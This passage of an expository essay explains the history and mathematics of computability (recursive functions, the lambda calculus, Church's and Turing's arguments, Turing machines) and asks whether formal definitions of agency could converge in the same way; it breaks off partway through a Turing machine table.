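# The convergence of definitions of computability, and whether agency could have one

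## What an effective method is, and what it means for definitions to agree

Computability theory is the branch of mathematical logic that studies which problems people or machines can solve by following fixed rules. It grew out of work in the 1930s, when several logicians, some unaware of one another, wrote exact definitions of calculating by a mechanical method. One definition used systems of equations, another a notation for functions, and a third an imaginary device that reads and writes on a paper tape. Although the definitions looked very different, within about two years these logicians had proved that all three describe the same class of functions. Most logicians now treat that class as the exact form of the once vague idea of mechanical calculation.

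People who study decision-making also have a vague idea, that of an agent, or something that acts to achieve goals. They too have proposed exact definitions, but nobody has shown that these agree. To ask whether they could, we need to know what it meant for the logicians' definitions to agree.

### Effective methods

"Effective", "systematic" and "mechanical" are technical words in logic, and they all mean the same thing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), a method for getting some result is effective when it meets four conditions:

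1. It consists of a finite number of exact instructions, each written with finitely many symbols.
2. Anyone who carries it out without error gets the result after finitely many steps.
3. A human being could carry it out, at least in principle, with no equipment beyond paper and pencil.
4. The work calls for no insight, intuition or ingenuity.

The usual example is the truth table. A formula built from simple statements with "and", "or", "not" and "if … then" is a tautology if it comes out true whether its parts are true or false. Take "(if p then q) or (if q then p)". A statement of the form "if p then q" is false only when p is true and q is false, so a clerk can fill in this table by rote:

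| p | q | if p then q | if q then p | whole formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | true |
| true | false | false | true | true |
| false | true | true | false | true |
| false | false | true | true | true |

The last column contains only "true", so the formula is a tautology. The clerk doesn't need to know what the formula means. A formula with 30 letters would need more than a billion rows, too many for a clerk to write out, but the method still meets the third condition, which only requires that it can be carried out "in principle".

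The second condition excludes even some purely mechanical instructions, such as "Go through all possible proofs, shortest first, until you find a proof of this formula." The search ends if the formula has a proof, but otherwise it runs forever, and the searcher can never tell whether a proof is still to come. So the search is not an effective method for deciding whether a formula has a proof.

Whether a method is effective also depends on the result it is meant to produce. Turing's *Chess* gives rules for choosing a move by adding up points, such as 1.0 for a threat of checkmate, 0.5 for a check, and 0.2 for each rank a pawn has advanced, with square roots taken to one decimal place. Anyone who can add can follow these rules, so they are an effective method for choosing a move. (Turing allowed ties to be broken at random or by a fixed extra rule, and the fixed rule keeps the instructions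 exact.) They are a poor method for winning, since in the game he printed they lost to a weak player by checkmate at move 29.

Logicians usually talk about functions rather than methods. An effectively calculable function is a function on the natural numbers whose values a person can find by an effective method. This definition also covers methods that work on formulas, because one can number the formulas of a logic mechanically. The truth-table test then becomes a function that gives 1 for the number of a tautology and 0 for the number of any other formula.

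### The problem that forced a definition

The four conditions are informal, and the fourth is the weakest because it leaves "insight" and "ingenuity" unexplained. This did no harm for most purposes until logicians took on what David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann called the main problem of mathematical logic in 1928.

The Entscheidungsproblem, German for "decision problem", is to find an effective method that will decide, for any formula of first-order logic, whether the formula is provable. First-order logic adds "all" and "some" to the logic of truth tables, so it can express most ordinary mathematical reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rise and Fall of the Entscheidungsproblem* gives two reasons why the problem seemed so important. A mathematician who fails to find a proof does not know whether there is none or whether she missed it, and a decision method would remove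 the doubt. Heinrich Behmann, one of Hilbert's group at Göttingen, called such a method a "philosophers' stone" that would let mathematicians delegate the proving of theorems to labourers. The method would also show whether a system of axioms is consistent, by testing whether a statement and its negation are both provable.

By 1930 there were methods for parts of the logic. Leopold Löwenheim had dealt with formulas whose predicates apply to one thing at a time ("x is red", but not "x is taller than y"). Frank Ramsey had dealt with formulas that state general laws, with every "for all" at the front and no "there exists". None of this work needed a definition of "effective method", because readers could see from the written method that it worked and that a clerk could follow it.

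To prove a negative answer, one must rule out every effective method, including those nobody has thought of yet. John von Neumann suspected in 1927 that no general method existed, but confessed that he had no idea how to prove it. In notes that remained unpublished until 2004, Alan Turing compared "systematic method" to "vegetable", a word people understand well enough until they have to deal with a greengrocer or a microbiologist and decide whether tomatoes or streptococci count. An impossibility proof requires a more precise definition, because one has to be able to say of any method "whether it is allowable or not".

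In a popular article, *Solvable and Unsolvable Problems* (1954), Turing illustrated the same contrast with the sliding puzzle that has fifteen numbered squares and one gap. A fairly simple rule determines whether a player can turn one arrangement into another, and stating the rule is enough to show that one exists. But no systematic test can determine, for every puzzle, whether it can be solved. To prove this, Turing first had to define exactly what counts as a puzzle and as a test.

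An impossibility proof does not need a full definition of an effective method. It needs only a property that every effective method has and that no solution of the problem could have. For example, by the first condition, every method is a finite string of symbols, so one can arrange all methods in a list. Georg Cantor had shown in 1874 that no list contains every real number, and similar reasoning shows that no list contains every function on the natural numbers. Some functions therefore have no effective method. But the argument does not identify any of them, so it does not settle Hilbert's problem.

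In 1936, Alonzo Church and Turing each settled the problem in the negative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* (2020) divides their arguments into three phases. First, they numbered the formulas, which turned the problem into a question about a set of natural numbers. Second, they proved that no function computable in an exactly defined sense decides which numbers belong to the set. Third, they argued that this definition covers everything an effective method can do, a claim now known as the Church–Turing thesis. The first two phases are ordinary mathematics. If the third were wrong, an effective method that the definition left out might still solve Hilbert's problem. A definition that was too broad would not undermine the result, because if no function in a larger class solves the problem, none in a smaller class within it does either.

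### Same class, different wording

The extension of a definition is the class of things it picks out, as distinct from the way it describes them. Consider two definitions of a class of positive whole numbers:

- numbers that equal some whole number multiplied by itself;
- numbers that have an odd number of divisors.

The number 16 fits both definitions, since it is 4 × 4 and has five divisors (1, 2, 4, 8, 16). The number 12 fits neither, since it isn't a square and has six divisors. Checking individual numbers can't prove that the definitions always agree, because they might disagree on a number nobody has tried. A proof has to show that every number that fits the first definition also fits the second, and that every number that fits the second also fits the first.

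Every square has an odd number of divisors. Each divisor d of a number n pairs with n/d, which is also a divisor. If n is 16, for example, 1 pairs with 16 and 2 pairs with 8. If n is k × k, then k pairs with itself, and it is the only divisor that does. All the others come in pairs, so the total is odd.

Every number n with an odd number of divisors is a square, because under the same pairing some divisor d must be its own partner. Then d = n/d, so n = d × d.

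If A and B are the two classes, the first argument shows that A lies inside B, and the second shows that B lies inside A. Both are needed to show that A = B. For example, every square number ends in 0, 1, 4, 5, 6 or 9, but 10 ends in 0 and is not a square, so the class of numbers ending in one of those digits is larger than the class of squares.

One half of such a proof can be much harder than the other. A formula of first-order logic is valid if it is true whatever its predicates stand for and whatever things it is about, as "everything is either F or not F" is. It is provable if it can be derived from the axioms. Showing that every provable formula is valid takes little more than checking the axioms and rules. Proving the converse, that every valid formula is provable, is much harder, and Kurt Gödel did it in his 1929 dissertation. Because of his result, the Entscheidungsproblem is the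 same problem whether logicians state it in terms of validity or provability.

Convergence, this report's central term for such agreement, means that separately framed formalizations of one notion (exact definitions offered in its place) have been proved to have the same extension. They can still differ in meaning. Turing's thesis is about computing machines and Church's is not, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts them as two theses about one class of functions. In *Computability and Recursion*, Soare recommends that logicians preserve the difference in meaning between "computability" and "recursion", although the formal definitions behind the two words pick out the same functions.

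### Why informal notions need axioms

One can prove that two formalizations agree because both have exact definitions. "Effectively calculable" has no exact definition, which is why Stephen Kleene, a student of Church's, wrote in 1952 that the Church–Turing thesis "cannot be proved".

Elliott Mendelson argued in 1990 that half of the Church-Turing thesis already has a proof. A Turing machine's program is a finite list of exact instructions that a clerk could follow without any ingenuity, so every function that a Turing machine computes is effectively calculable. Mendelson thought this proof was as clear as any he had seen in mathematics, even though effective calculability is an informal notion.

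Mendelson is right that the argument is convincing, but it relies on the premise that any function whose values a clerk can find by following such a list counts as effectively calculable. This premise is an axiom about the informal notion, and nobody states it because everyone accepts it. His example shows that such axioms can be tacit, but we still can't prove a theorem about an informal notion without assuming something about that notion.

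Church reported in 1935 that Gödel had proposed leaving "effective calculability" undefined, stating axioms that express its generally accepted properties, and seeing what followed. But a proof from axioms convinces only those who already think the axioms are true of the informal notion, which the proof itself cannot show. Turing described the status of a closely related claim about puzzles as "something between a theorem and a definition".

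### Agents, optimizers and goals

The vocabulary of agency is now about where "systematic method" was before 1936. In ordinary words, an agent is something that acts on its surroundings in light of what it observes and its goals. A person and a fox are both agents, while a thermostat is a doubtful case. An optimizer moves a situation towards states that rank high by some standard, like an engineer who keeps adjusting a bridge design to make it lighter. A ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl is a doubtful case. Goal-directedness is the degree to which a goal that a system pursues explains its behaviour.

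A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, for every situation a system may face. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, or to whole histories, to represent how strongly someone or something prefers each.

Turing's chess scheme shows how these terms fit together and where they become hard to apply. It is a policy, since it gives a move for every position. Its points resemble a utility function but apply to positions in the middle of a game, whereas a utility function for chess might give 1 to a win, ½ to a draw and 0 to a loss. It is less clear whether the scheme has the goal of winning. In his notes on the game, Turing called one fork "unforeseen" and commented "Heads in the sand!" on two of the moves, though the scheme chose its moves only by arithmetic. Some readers will take these comments as a fair description and others as a joke, and there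 is no agreed test to decide between them.

### Agreement about degrees

A function either has an effective method or it does not, but goal-directedness seems to come in degrees. Most people would say that a fox is more goal-directed than a thermostat. A definition of a graded notion therefore has to rank systems as well as pick out a class of them.

Suppose two measures, m₁ and m₂, each give a number to every system of some kind. They converge if, for every pair of systems x and y,

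m₁(x) ≥ m₁(y) if and only if m₂(x) ≥ m₂(y).

The phrase "if and only if" again requires two proofs, one in each direction. Two measures can agree without giving the same numbers. Celsius and Fahrenheit give different readings for the same bath, but they always rank baths in the same order of temperature, because one scale is a strictly increasing function of the other (F = 1.8C + 32). Any such change of scale preserves the order. If one measure gives a fox, a chess program and a thermostat the invented scores 9, 5 and 1, and another gives them 81, 25 and 1, the two agree. A third measure that gives 9, 1 and 5 does not agree with either, because it ranks the thermostat above the chess program.

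This is a strict standard. A measure that ranks a thermostat level with a stone disagrees with one that separates them. A high correlation is not enough, since two measures can correlate closely over a hundred tested systems and still rank the next pair in opposite orders. But some apparent disagreements are small. Two people may rank every system alike and still disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent because one sets a higher cut-off.

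### Three questions for every case

Definitions must apply to the same objects before they can be compared. Even in the 1930s the objects did not match exactly. Church defined a class of functions of positive integers, while Turing's definition also dealt with real numbers, so their definitions coincide only for the functions that both cover. Definitions of agency can differ much more in what they apply to. One may apply to a policy, another to a policy together with its environment, and a third to a physical object. Someone has to supply a translation between them before we can ask whether they agree.

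Two definitions can agree by picking out the same class or the same ordering. Showing that they agree requires a proof in both directions, but one counterexample is enough to show that they don't. If nobody has found a proof or a counterexample, the question is open, and that is not evidence that the definitions conflict.

Agreement between definitions is stronger evidence that they are correct when people reached them independently. If one definition is a rewording of another, their agreement is no surprise and lends little support to the argument from convergence, the inference from agreement to correctness. Turing was already preparing his paper for publication when he learned of Church's proposal, and he then proved that the two definitions were equivalent. Meanwhile, Emil Post had independently arrived at substantially the same analysis of effective methods as Turing, with a human worker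 who marks and erases boxes in place of the machine.

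## Recursive functions and the lambda calculus

The first class of calculable functions that logicians defined exactly turned out to be too small. Gödel used it in 1931 to prove that arithmetic contains statements nobody can prove or refute from its axioms, and he called its members "recursive". They are now called the primitive recursive functions, a name the logician Rózsa Péter gave them. The class contains almost every function of whole numbers that mathematicians meet outside logic, but it leaves out some that a clerk could calculate by rote. In the 1930s logicians replaced it with wider definitions, one based on equations and another on a notation for functions, the lambda calculus.

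### Primitive recursion

The construction starts from the number 0, the successor function s(x) = x + 1, and the functions that pick out one item from a list of inputs. There are two ways to build new functions from these. Composition feeds the output of one function into another. Primitive recursion makes a function h out of two functions f and g that we already have:

- h(x, 0) = f(x)
- h(x, y + 1) = g(x, y, h(x, y))

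The first line fixes the value at 0, and the second gives each later value in terms of the one before. Addition fits the pattern, with x + 0 = x and x + (y + 1) = (x + y) + 1. To find 2 + 3, a clerk unwinds the second equation until the first applies:

2 + 3 = (2 + 2) + 1 = ((2 + 1) + 1) + 1 = (((2 + 0) + 1) + 1) + 1 = 5.

Multiplication is repeated addition, and exponentiation is repeated multiplication. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy extends this series to a test for prime numbers and to functions that encode a list of numbers as one number. For the list 3, 1, adding one to each entry and using the results as exponents of successive primes gives 2⁴ × 3² = 144. Factorizing 144 recovers the list. This encoding is called Gödel numbering when the list stands for a formula or a proof, and much of what follows depends on it.

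A primitive recursive calculation always ends, because y drops by one at each step until it reaches 0.

### Two functions that it leaves out

Every primitive recursive function has a finite definition, so we can list the definitions mechanically and obtain a list f₀, f₁, f₂, … of all the primitive recursive functions of one number. Now define a new function, the diagonal function, by

d(n) = fₙ(n) + 1.

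If d were on the list, it would be fₖ for some k. Then fₖ(k) = d(k) = fₖ(k) + 1, which is impossible. Yet a clerk can calculate d by writing out the nth definition, working out its value at n, and adding 1. So d is effectively calculable but not primitive recursive.

This is Cantor's argument again, but because the list is mechanical, the missing function is one we can calculate.

One might object that d is artificial and depends on how we number the definitions. Wilhelm Ackermann had already found a more natural example, in work he published in 1928. Péter's simpler version of 1935 has three equations:

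- A(0, y) = y + 1
- A(x + 1, 0) = A(x, 1)
- A(x + 1, y + 1) = A(x, A(x + 1, y))

For instance, A(1, 1) = A(0, A(1, 0)) = A(0, A(0, 1)) = A(0, 2) = 3. The calculation always ends, since each use of the equations either lowers the first input or keeps it and lowers the second. But the values grow at a startling rate:

| | y = 0 | y = 1 | y = 2 | y = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
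| x = 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| x = 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| x = 3 | 5 | 13 | 29 | 61 |
| x = 4 | 13 | 65,533 | 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ − 3 | 2 to the power 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, minus 3 |

Each row is a primitive recursive function, but the function A that defines the whole table is not. For any primitive recursive f, there is a row k such that f(y) < A(k, y) for every y. If A were primitive recursive, then A(y, y) would be too, so some row k would satisfy A(y, y) < A(k, y) for every y. Setting y = k would give A(k, k) < A(k, k), which is impossible.

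Adding A and d to the starting functions would still leave some calculable functions out, because we could list the enlarged class and diagonalize again. Turner (2006) states in *Church's Thesis and Functional Programming* that any effective list of calculable functions, each with a value for every number, is incomplete. Any definition made of finite recipes therefore seems bound to leave something out.

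### Equations and searches

In 1931 the French logician Jacques Herbrand suggested to Gödel, in a letter, that a function might count as recursive if some set of equations has it as the only solution. Gödel gave the idea a more exact form in lectures at Princeton in 1934. Take these three equations:

- φ(0) = 0
- ψ(x) = φ(x) + 1
- φ(x + 1) = ψ(x) + 1

The two functions depend on each other, so the equations do not have the form of a primitive recursion. A clerk can still use them to calculate φ, which doubles its input. The first equation gives φ(0) = 0, from which the clerk gets ψ(0) = 1, φ(1) = 2, ψ(1) = 3 and φ(2) = 4 in turn.

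The clerk used only two rules. The first allows a variable to be replaced by a number throughout an equation. The second allows an expression such as ψ(1) to be replaced by its value once that value has been derived. A function f is general recursive if there is a finite system of equations from which, for every input n, these rules yield f(n) = m for the correct value m and no other. Every primitive recursive function meets this definition, and so does Ackermann's function, because Péter's three equations are such a system.

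Gödel made a seemingly minor but important change to Herbrand's idea. Herbrand asked for a unique solution, whereas Gödel asked that a clerk be able to derive the values by fixed rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Recursive Functions* report a later result of Grzegorczyk, Mostowski and Ryll-Nardzewski (1958) that, on an ordinary reading, Herbrand's wording picks out the hyperarithmetical functions, a larger class that includes functions no system of Gödel's kind can define. Since definitions that sound this similar can pick out different classes, agreement between definitions that sound quite different is more striking.

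Under Gödel's definition, some systems of equations fail to define a function. The system with the two equations φ(x) = 0 and φ(x) = 1 is contradictory, and φ(x) = φ(x) is true of every function. In larger systems such faults can be hard to see, and there is no general test for them.

Another way to go beyond primitive recursion is to allow searches. The minimization operator, written μ, takes a relation R that a clerk can check and yields a function:

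μy R(x, y) = the least y for which R(x, y) holds.

Let R(x, y) mean that y × y = x. Given x, the clerk tries y = 0, then 1, then 2, and stops at the first y for which R(x, y) holds. For x = 16 the search stops at 4, but for x = 12 it never stops, so the function has no value there. A partial function may lack a value at some inputs, while a total function has a value everywhere. The partial recursive functions are those we can build from the starting functions by composition, primitive recursion and minimization. The total ones are exactly the general recursive functions.

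Kleene's normal form theorem shows how little searching is needed. There are two fixed primitive recursive ingredients, a relation T and a function U, such that every general recursive function f of one number has the form

f(x) = U(μy T(e, x, y))

for some number e. Here e is the Gödel number of a system of equations for f. The relation T(e, x, y) holds when y is the Gödel number of a derivation, from those equations, that ends by giving a value for f(x), and U reads off that value. With the doubling equations and x = 2, the search runs through the numbers until it reaches one that encodes a derivation of φ(2) = 4, and U extracts the 4. Checking a given derivation is routine work of bounded length. Only finding it takes an open-ended search, and one such search is enough for any general recursive function.

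People often asked Kleene how he had thought of the theorem. In *Origins of Recursive Function Theory* (1981), he answered that his earlier work on the lambda calculus had accustomed him to treating primitive recursion and searching as the basic ingredients.

### The lambda calculus

In the autumn of 1931 Church was teaching a course at Princeton on a new system of logic, which included a notation for functions. Kleene explains the need for the notation with the expression x⁴ + 3x² + 2. The expression can refer to the function's values, as when someone says it is never less than 2, or to the function itself, as when someone says it is even, meaning that replacing x by −x changes nothing. Church removed this ambiguity by writing λx[x⁴ + 3x² + 2] for the function.

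The lambda calculus is what remains when we take away the numbers, the plus signs and the rest of the logic. Its terms are of three kinds:

- a variable, such as x;
- an application AB, which stands for the function A applied to B;
- an abstraction λx.A, which stands for the function that takes x to A.

Where brackets are missing, applications group to the left, so fgh means (fg)h. A function of two inputs takes them one at a time.

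The main rule is substitution, which lets us rewrite (λx.A)B as A with B in place of x. So (λx.x)y becomes y. Sometimes we must rename a variable first. In (λx.λy.x)y, substituting without renaming would give λy.y, a function that returns its input. Renaming the inner y to z gives the correct result, λz.y, a function that returns y whatever its input.

A term to which the rule no longer applies is in normal form. Some terms never reach one, such as (λx.xx)(λx.xx), because applying the rule gives the same term back. Church and another of his students, J. Barkley Rosser, proved that a term has at most one normal form, apart from the names of its variables. The order in which we rewrite its parts may affect whether we reach the normal form but cannot lead us to a different one.

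The calculus has no numbers, so Church chose a term to stand for each one. He began at 1, but the usual modern list begins at 0:

- λa.λb.b stands for 0
- λa.λb.ab stands for 1
- λa.λb.a(ab) stands for 2
- λa.λb.a(a(ab)) stands for 3

These terms are called Church numerals. The numeral for n takes a function a and an object b, and applies a n times, starting with b. A function f is λ-definable if there is a term F such that, for every n, F applied to the numeral for n reduces to the numeral for f(n).

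Turner gives λm.λn.λa.λb.ma(nab) as the term for addition. Its body applies a to b n times and then m more times. To add 2 and 3, we first substitute the two numerals for m and n:

λa.λb.2a(3ab)

By the definition of 3, the part 3ab reduces to a(a(ab)). By the definition of 2, the part 2a reduces to λd.a(ad). That leaves

λa.λb.(λd.a(ad))(a(a(ab)))

and one more substitution, of a(a(ab)) for d, gives

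λa.λb.a(a(a(a(ab)))).

The variable a now occurs five times in front of b, so this is the numeral for 5. The clerk who worked through the equations for 2 + 3 got the same answer by a quite different method.

### The predecessor function

Addition is easy in this notation because a numeral repeats an operation. Subtraction is much harder because it isn't obvious how repeating an operation could give one fewer. The simplest case is the predecessor function, which takes 2 to 1, 3 to 2, and so on. Kleene needed it in his doctoral work to prove that two numbers with the same successor are equal. He first proposed changing the numerals so that the predecessor would be simple to define. Church refused because he had chosen his own numerals to make definitions by induction easy.

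As Kleene tells it, the solution came to him in a dentist's office in late January or early February 1932. Start with the triple (1, 1, 1), and repeatedly replace (p, q, r) by (q, r, r + 1):

(1, 1, 1) → (1, 1, 2) → (1, 2, 3) → (2, 3, 4) → (3, 4, 5)

After one, two, three and four steps, the first entry is 1, 1, 2 and 3. These are the predecessors of 1, 2, 3 and 4, if 1 counts as its own predecessor. The numeral for n can apply the replacement n times, and another term then keeps only the first entry. When Kleene showed this to Church, Church replied that he had just about convinced himself that no term for the predecessor existed.

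If Church doubted that the notation covered this function, he cannot have designed it to cover all calculable functions. He and Kleene went on to think of more calculable functions, and Kleene found terms for them all. By the spring of 1934, however, Kleene and Rosser had proved the logic around the notation inconsistent, and Kleene rewrote his thesis so that the theory of λ-definable functions no longer depended on that logic.

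### Proving that the two definitions agree

In 1936 Church and Kleene each published a proof that the λ-definable functions are exactly the general recursive functions. Such a proof has two parts, one showing that every λ-definable function is general recursive and the other that every general recursive function is λ-definable.

For the first half, we need a term for every general recursive function. The normal form theorem reduces this to finding terms for the starting functions and showing how terms can imitate composition, primitive recursion and minimization.

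The starting functions and composition can each be written in one line of lambda calculus. The successor function is λn.λa.λb.a(nab), and the function that returns the first of two inputs is λx.λy.x. If F and G define two functions, then λx.F(Gx) defines their composition.

Primitive recursion can use a variant of the trick with triples. To calculate a factorial, carry along a pair made of a counter and the value so far. At each step add 1 to the counter and multiply the value by the new counter:

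(0, 1) → (1, 1) → (2, 2) → (3, 6) → (4, 24)

The numeral for 4 repeats the step four times, and the second entry is 4! = 24. The term λz.zAB serves as the pair of A and B, since applying it to λx.λy.x gives A and applying it to λx.λy.y gives B. (Kleene's own construction was more roundabout and used a method of definition by cases that occurred to him at a concert.)

Minimization needs a term that can call on itself. Turner uses one due to the logician Haskell Curry:

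Y = λf.(λx.f(xx))(λx.f(xx))

For any term G, the terms YG and G(YG) can be converted into each other, so G receives YG, the term we are defining, as its input. Suppose that F defines a function and we want the least y at which its value is 0. Let G be a term that takes a procedure s and a number y, returns y if Fy is 0, and otherwise applies s to y + 1. Then YG, applied to 0, tries 0, 1, 2 and so on until it finds a y for which Fy is 0. If there is none, the rewriting goes on forever. Kleene named the search term he had built in 1932 with a letter P for "perpetual motion".

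The second half of the proof starts with a term F that defines some function and shows that the function is general recursive. This is done by turning rewriting into arithmetic. Church (1936), in *An Unsolvable Problem of Elementary Number Theory*, gave the number 1 to the symbol λ, 11 to every opening bracket, 13 to every closing bracket, and the primes from 17 upwards to the variables. A string of symbols then becomes a product of prime powers. The formula λa[a], for example, becomes 2¹ × 3¹⁷ × 5¹¹ × 7¹⁷ × 11¹³, a number with 45 digits. Operations on formulas become functions of such numbers, and Church lists the ones he needs, all of them recursive. To find the value of F at n:

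1. Find the code of the numeral for n.
2. Combine it with the code of F to get the code of F applied to that numeral.
3. List the codes of all formulas into which this one can be converted.
4. Search the list for the first formula in normal form.
5. Read off the number for which that formula stands.

Step 4 is a minimization, and by the theorem about normal forms, the search cannot return a wrong answer. Every step is recursive, so the whole function is recursive.

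Church credited the proof chiefly to Kleene, with contributions from Rosser and himself. He also wrote that the agreement of two such different and equally natural definitions strengthened the case for both. A letter he wrote in November 1935 is some evidence that he had expected them to agree. In it he recalled telling Gödel, who distrusted the lambda calculus as a definition, that he would undertake to prove that the lambda calculus included any better definition.

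### Why the diagonal argument fails here

The diagonal argument had shown that the primitive recursive functions do not include every effectively calculable function, and it seemed to apply to any later definition too. When Church proposed that the λ-definable functions are all the effectively calculable ones, Kleene tried to refute him with the same argument. He soon saw that the diagonal step could not be carried out effectively, and he "became overnight a supporter of the thesis".

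To see what stopped him, list the partial recursive functions of one number as φ₀, φ₁, φ₂, …, using the number e in the normal form theorem as the index. Define d(n) = φₙ(n) + 1. This function is itself partial recursive, since a clerk can look up the nth definition, calculate its value at n, and add 1. So d is φₖ for some k, and

φₖ(k) = φₖ(k) + 1.

This equation would be a contradiction for a primitive recursive function, because both sides would be numbers. Here it implies only that φₖ(k) has no value, so a clerk who tries to calculate d at its own index k never finishes.

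Listing only the total functions does not repair the argument. The diagonal function would then be total and missing from the list, but if a recursive function produced the list, the diagonal function would be general recursive and would have to appear on it. So no recursive function can produce the list. Setting d(n) to 0 whenever φₙ(n) has no value does not repair the argument either. It gives a total function outside the class, but calculating that function requires knowing which searches will never end, and no recursive function can decide that.

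These are theorems about recursive functions. They do not exclude some other effective method for telling which searches end, and a person who had one could calculate a function outside the class. What Kleene found, then, was that the standard way of producing counterexamples no longer worked without an unheard-of method to help it. That is a good reason to change one's mind, though it falls short of proof. (His account also dates from almost fifty years after the event.)

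Church proved that no recursive function can decide whether a formula of the lambda calculus has a normal form. Suppose one could. List the formulas that have a normal form as A₁, A₂, and so on. Define E(n) as m + 1 if Aₙ applied to the numeral for n reduces to the numeral for some m, and as 1 if it reduces to no numeral. E would then be recursive, so some formula would define it. That formula has a normal form, so it is Aₖ for some k. Aₖ applied to the numeral for k must therefore reduce to the numeral for E(k), but then the definition of E gives E(k) = E(k) + 1, a contradiction. This was the first problem proved unsolvable, and Church used the result to derive his negative answer to the Entscheidungsproblem.

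### Church's argument from single steps

All of this leaves open whether every effectively calculable function is recursive. Church gave two arguments that it is, both with the same structure.

The first begins with a person calculating F(n). The person writes down a series of expressions, each determined by n and the expressions before it, until it is clear that the calculation has ended and what the answer is. Gödel's method codes these expressions as numbers. A function G takes n and the code of everything written so far, and gives the code of the next expression or a signal to stop. A second function, H, reads off the answer at the end. If G and H are recursive, then so is F, because F can be computed by searching for the first completed calculation and reading its result.

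Church's other argument replaces the calculation with a system of logic. Suppose that for every n the system contains a proof of the correct equation F(n) = m and of no incorrect one. If the rules of proof are recursive and some recursive function lists the axioms, then F is again recursive, because we can search through the theorems until we find the equation that gives F(n).

Both arguments prove that a function calculated by a chain of recursive steps is itself recursive, even if we cannot say in advance how many steps there will be. Primitive recursive functions lack this property, since Ackermann's function is not primitive recursive although every step in calculating it is. But we know only that each step is effectively calculable, and Church's argument works only "if we take the effective calculability of G and H to mean recursiveness". He therefore assumes for single steps what he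 wants to establish for whole calculations. He defends this in a footnote, saying that without some such interpretation it is difficult to see how the notion of an algorithm could have any exact meaning.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Alonzo Church* sets out the dispute over this assumption. Wilfried Sieg, a philosopher and historian of logic, calls it the real stumbling block because Church offers no argument for it. Robin Gandy, a logician and former student of Turing's, raised the more specific worry that mathematicians might one day adopt an entirely new kind of rule whose individual steps are not recursive. According to the supplement, nothing in Church's reasoning is circular.

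The Polish logician Józef Pepis had raised a version of this worry in correspondence with Church. Pepis believed that some calculable functions are not recursive. Church replied that if a function is effectively calculable, each of its values must have a valid proof. But for any function that is not general recursive, some values have no proof in *Principia Mathematica*, in set theory, or in any other system of logic that he knew of, provided the system is free of a certain kind of inconsistency. A counterexample would therefore require "an utterly new principle of logic".

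That makes a counterexample look very unlikely, but it generalizes from the systems of logic that people had invented by the 1930s, and Gandy worried about systems not yet invented. To rule out a counterexample there too, someone had to show that any single step a person can take in calculating by rote must be recursive. Gandy thought Turing had done so by starting from the person who does the calculating.

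## Turing machines

Church had assumed that every step in a calculation is recursive. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, asked what a single step can be. A "computer" was then a person, and many thousands worked as computers in business, government and research (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Turing described how such a person works by rote, split the work into steps so simple that it is hard to imagine splitting them further, and designed a machine that takes the same steps. If his description is right, the machine can calculate anything the person can.

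### The person at the desk

The person writes symbols on squared paper, like the paper in a child's arithmetic book. People often use both dimensions of a page, as in long multiplication, but they could write everything on one line. Turing therefore gives the person a tape, a strip of paper one square high. He then argues that the person's work is limited in several ways.

There can be only finitely many different symbols, because if there were infinitely many, some would look too alike for anyone to tell apart. In a footnote, Turing makes this exact by treating a symbol as a patch of ink and measuring the difference between two symbols by how much ink has to move, and how far, to turn one into the other. The limit matters little, because a person who needs more symbols can use strings of them, as we do when we write 17.

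A person can also take in only so many squares at a glance. We can't tell 9999999999999999 from 999999999999999 without ticking off the digits. For a similar reason, the person's attention can move only a limited distance in one step. Turing argues that turning straight to a numbered theorem, however far back it is, is no exception, because this works only while the numbers are short. In a paper long enough to contain Theorem 157767733443477, the reader would have to compare numbers digit by digit, so finding the theorem would take many steps.

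The person's next step depends on the symbols in view and on the person's "state of mind", such as remembering to carry one. Turing claims that the number of these states is finite too, because the person would confuse some of them if there were infinitely many. A person who has to keep track of more can write it on the tape. The person changes at most one symbol in a step, because any larger change is a series of smaller ones.

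Each limit on the person becomes a feature of the machine:

| The person | The machine |
|---|---|
| can distinguish finitely many symbols | has a finite alphabet, with at most one symbol to a square |
| takes in a limited number of squares at a glance | scans one square at a time |
| shifts attention a limited distance | moves one square to the left or right |
| has finitely many states of mind | has finitely many internal states |
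| changes at most one symbol per step | changes at most the symbol on the scanned square |

The person may take in several squares at once, while the machine scans only one. Turing says only that this makes no essential difference. The reason is that a machine can scan five squares one after another, changing its state each time to record what was there. If each square is blank or holds one of ten digits, five squares can be filled in 11⁵ = 161,051 ways, so the machine may need many states, but only a finite number.

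The claim about states of mind is the weakest part of the argument, since nobody knows how to count them. Turing also gave a version that avoids them. He imagines a person who does one step at a sitting and then leaves a note explaining how to go on. The note and the tape together determine the next step, whoever takes it. Turing assumes here that first-order logic can express the rule that leads from one note and tape to the next, which seems reasonable if the instructions are exact.

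Turing wrote that all such arguments are "appeals to intuition" and therefore "rather unsatisfactory mathematically". To support them, he showed that machines can compute many familiar numbers, including π, e and every real solution of a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients.

Even if Turing's analysis is unsatisfactory, it supplies the reason Church's argument lacked for assuming that each step of a computation is recursive. If Turing's limits on the person computing hold, each step depends only on a state and a few symbols, which have finitely many combinations. We could list every combination in a table with the right move beside it, and any function with a finite table is recursive. Anyone who shares Gandy's worry about new kinds of rule therefore has to say which limit such a rule would break.

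### The machine and a short run

A Turing machine has a tape of squares, each of which is blank or holds one symbol from a finite list. At any moment the machine scans one square and is in one of finitely many states, q₁, q₂, …, qₙ. Its program is a table of the form

(state, scanned symbol) → (symbol to print, move, next state)

where the move is one square left, one square right, or none. If the table has no line for the current state and symbol, the machine stops.

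A person adding one to a binary number by hand starts at the right-hand end, changes each 1 to 0 until they reach a 0 or run out of digits, and puts a 1 there. The machine defined by the following table does the same. It starts in state q₁ on the leftmost digit.

| State | Scanned | Print | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q₁ | 0 | 0 | right | q₁ |
| q₁ | 1 | 1 | right | q₁ |
| q₁ | blank | blank | left | q₂ |
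| q₂ | 1 | 0 | left | q₂ |
| q₂ | 0 | 1 | none | q₃ |
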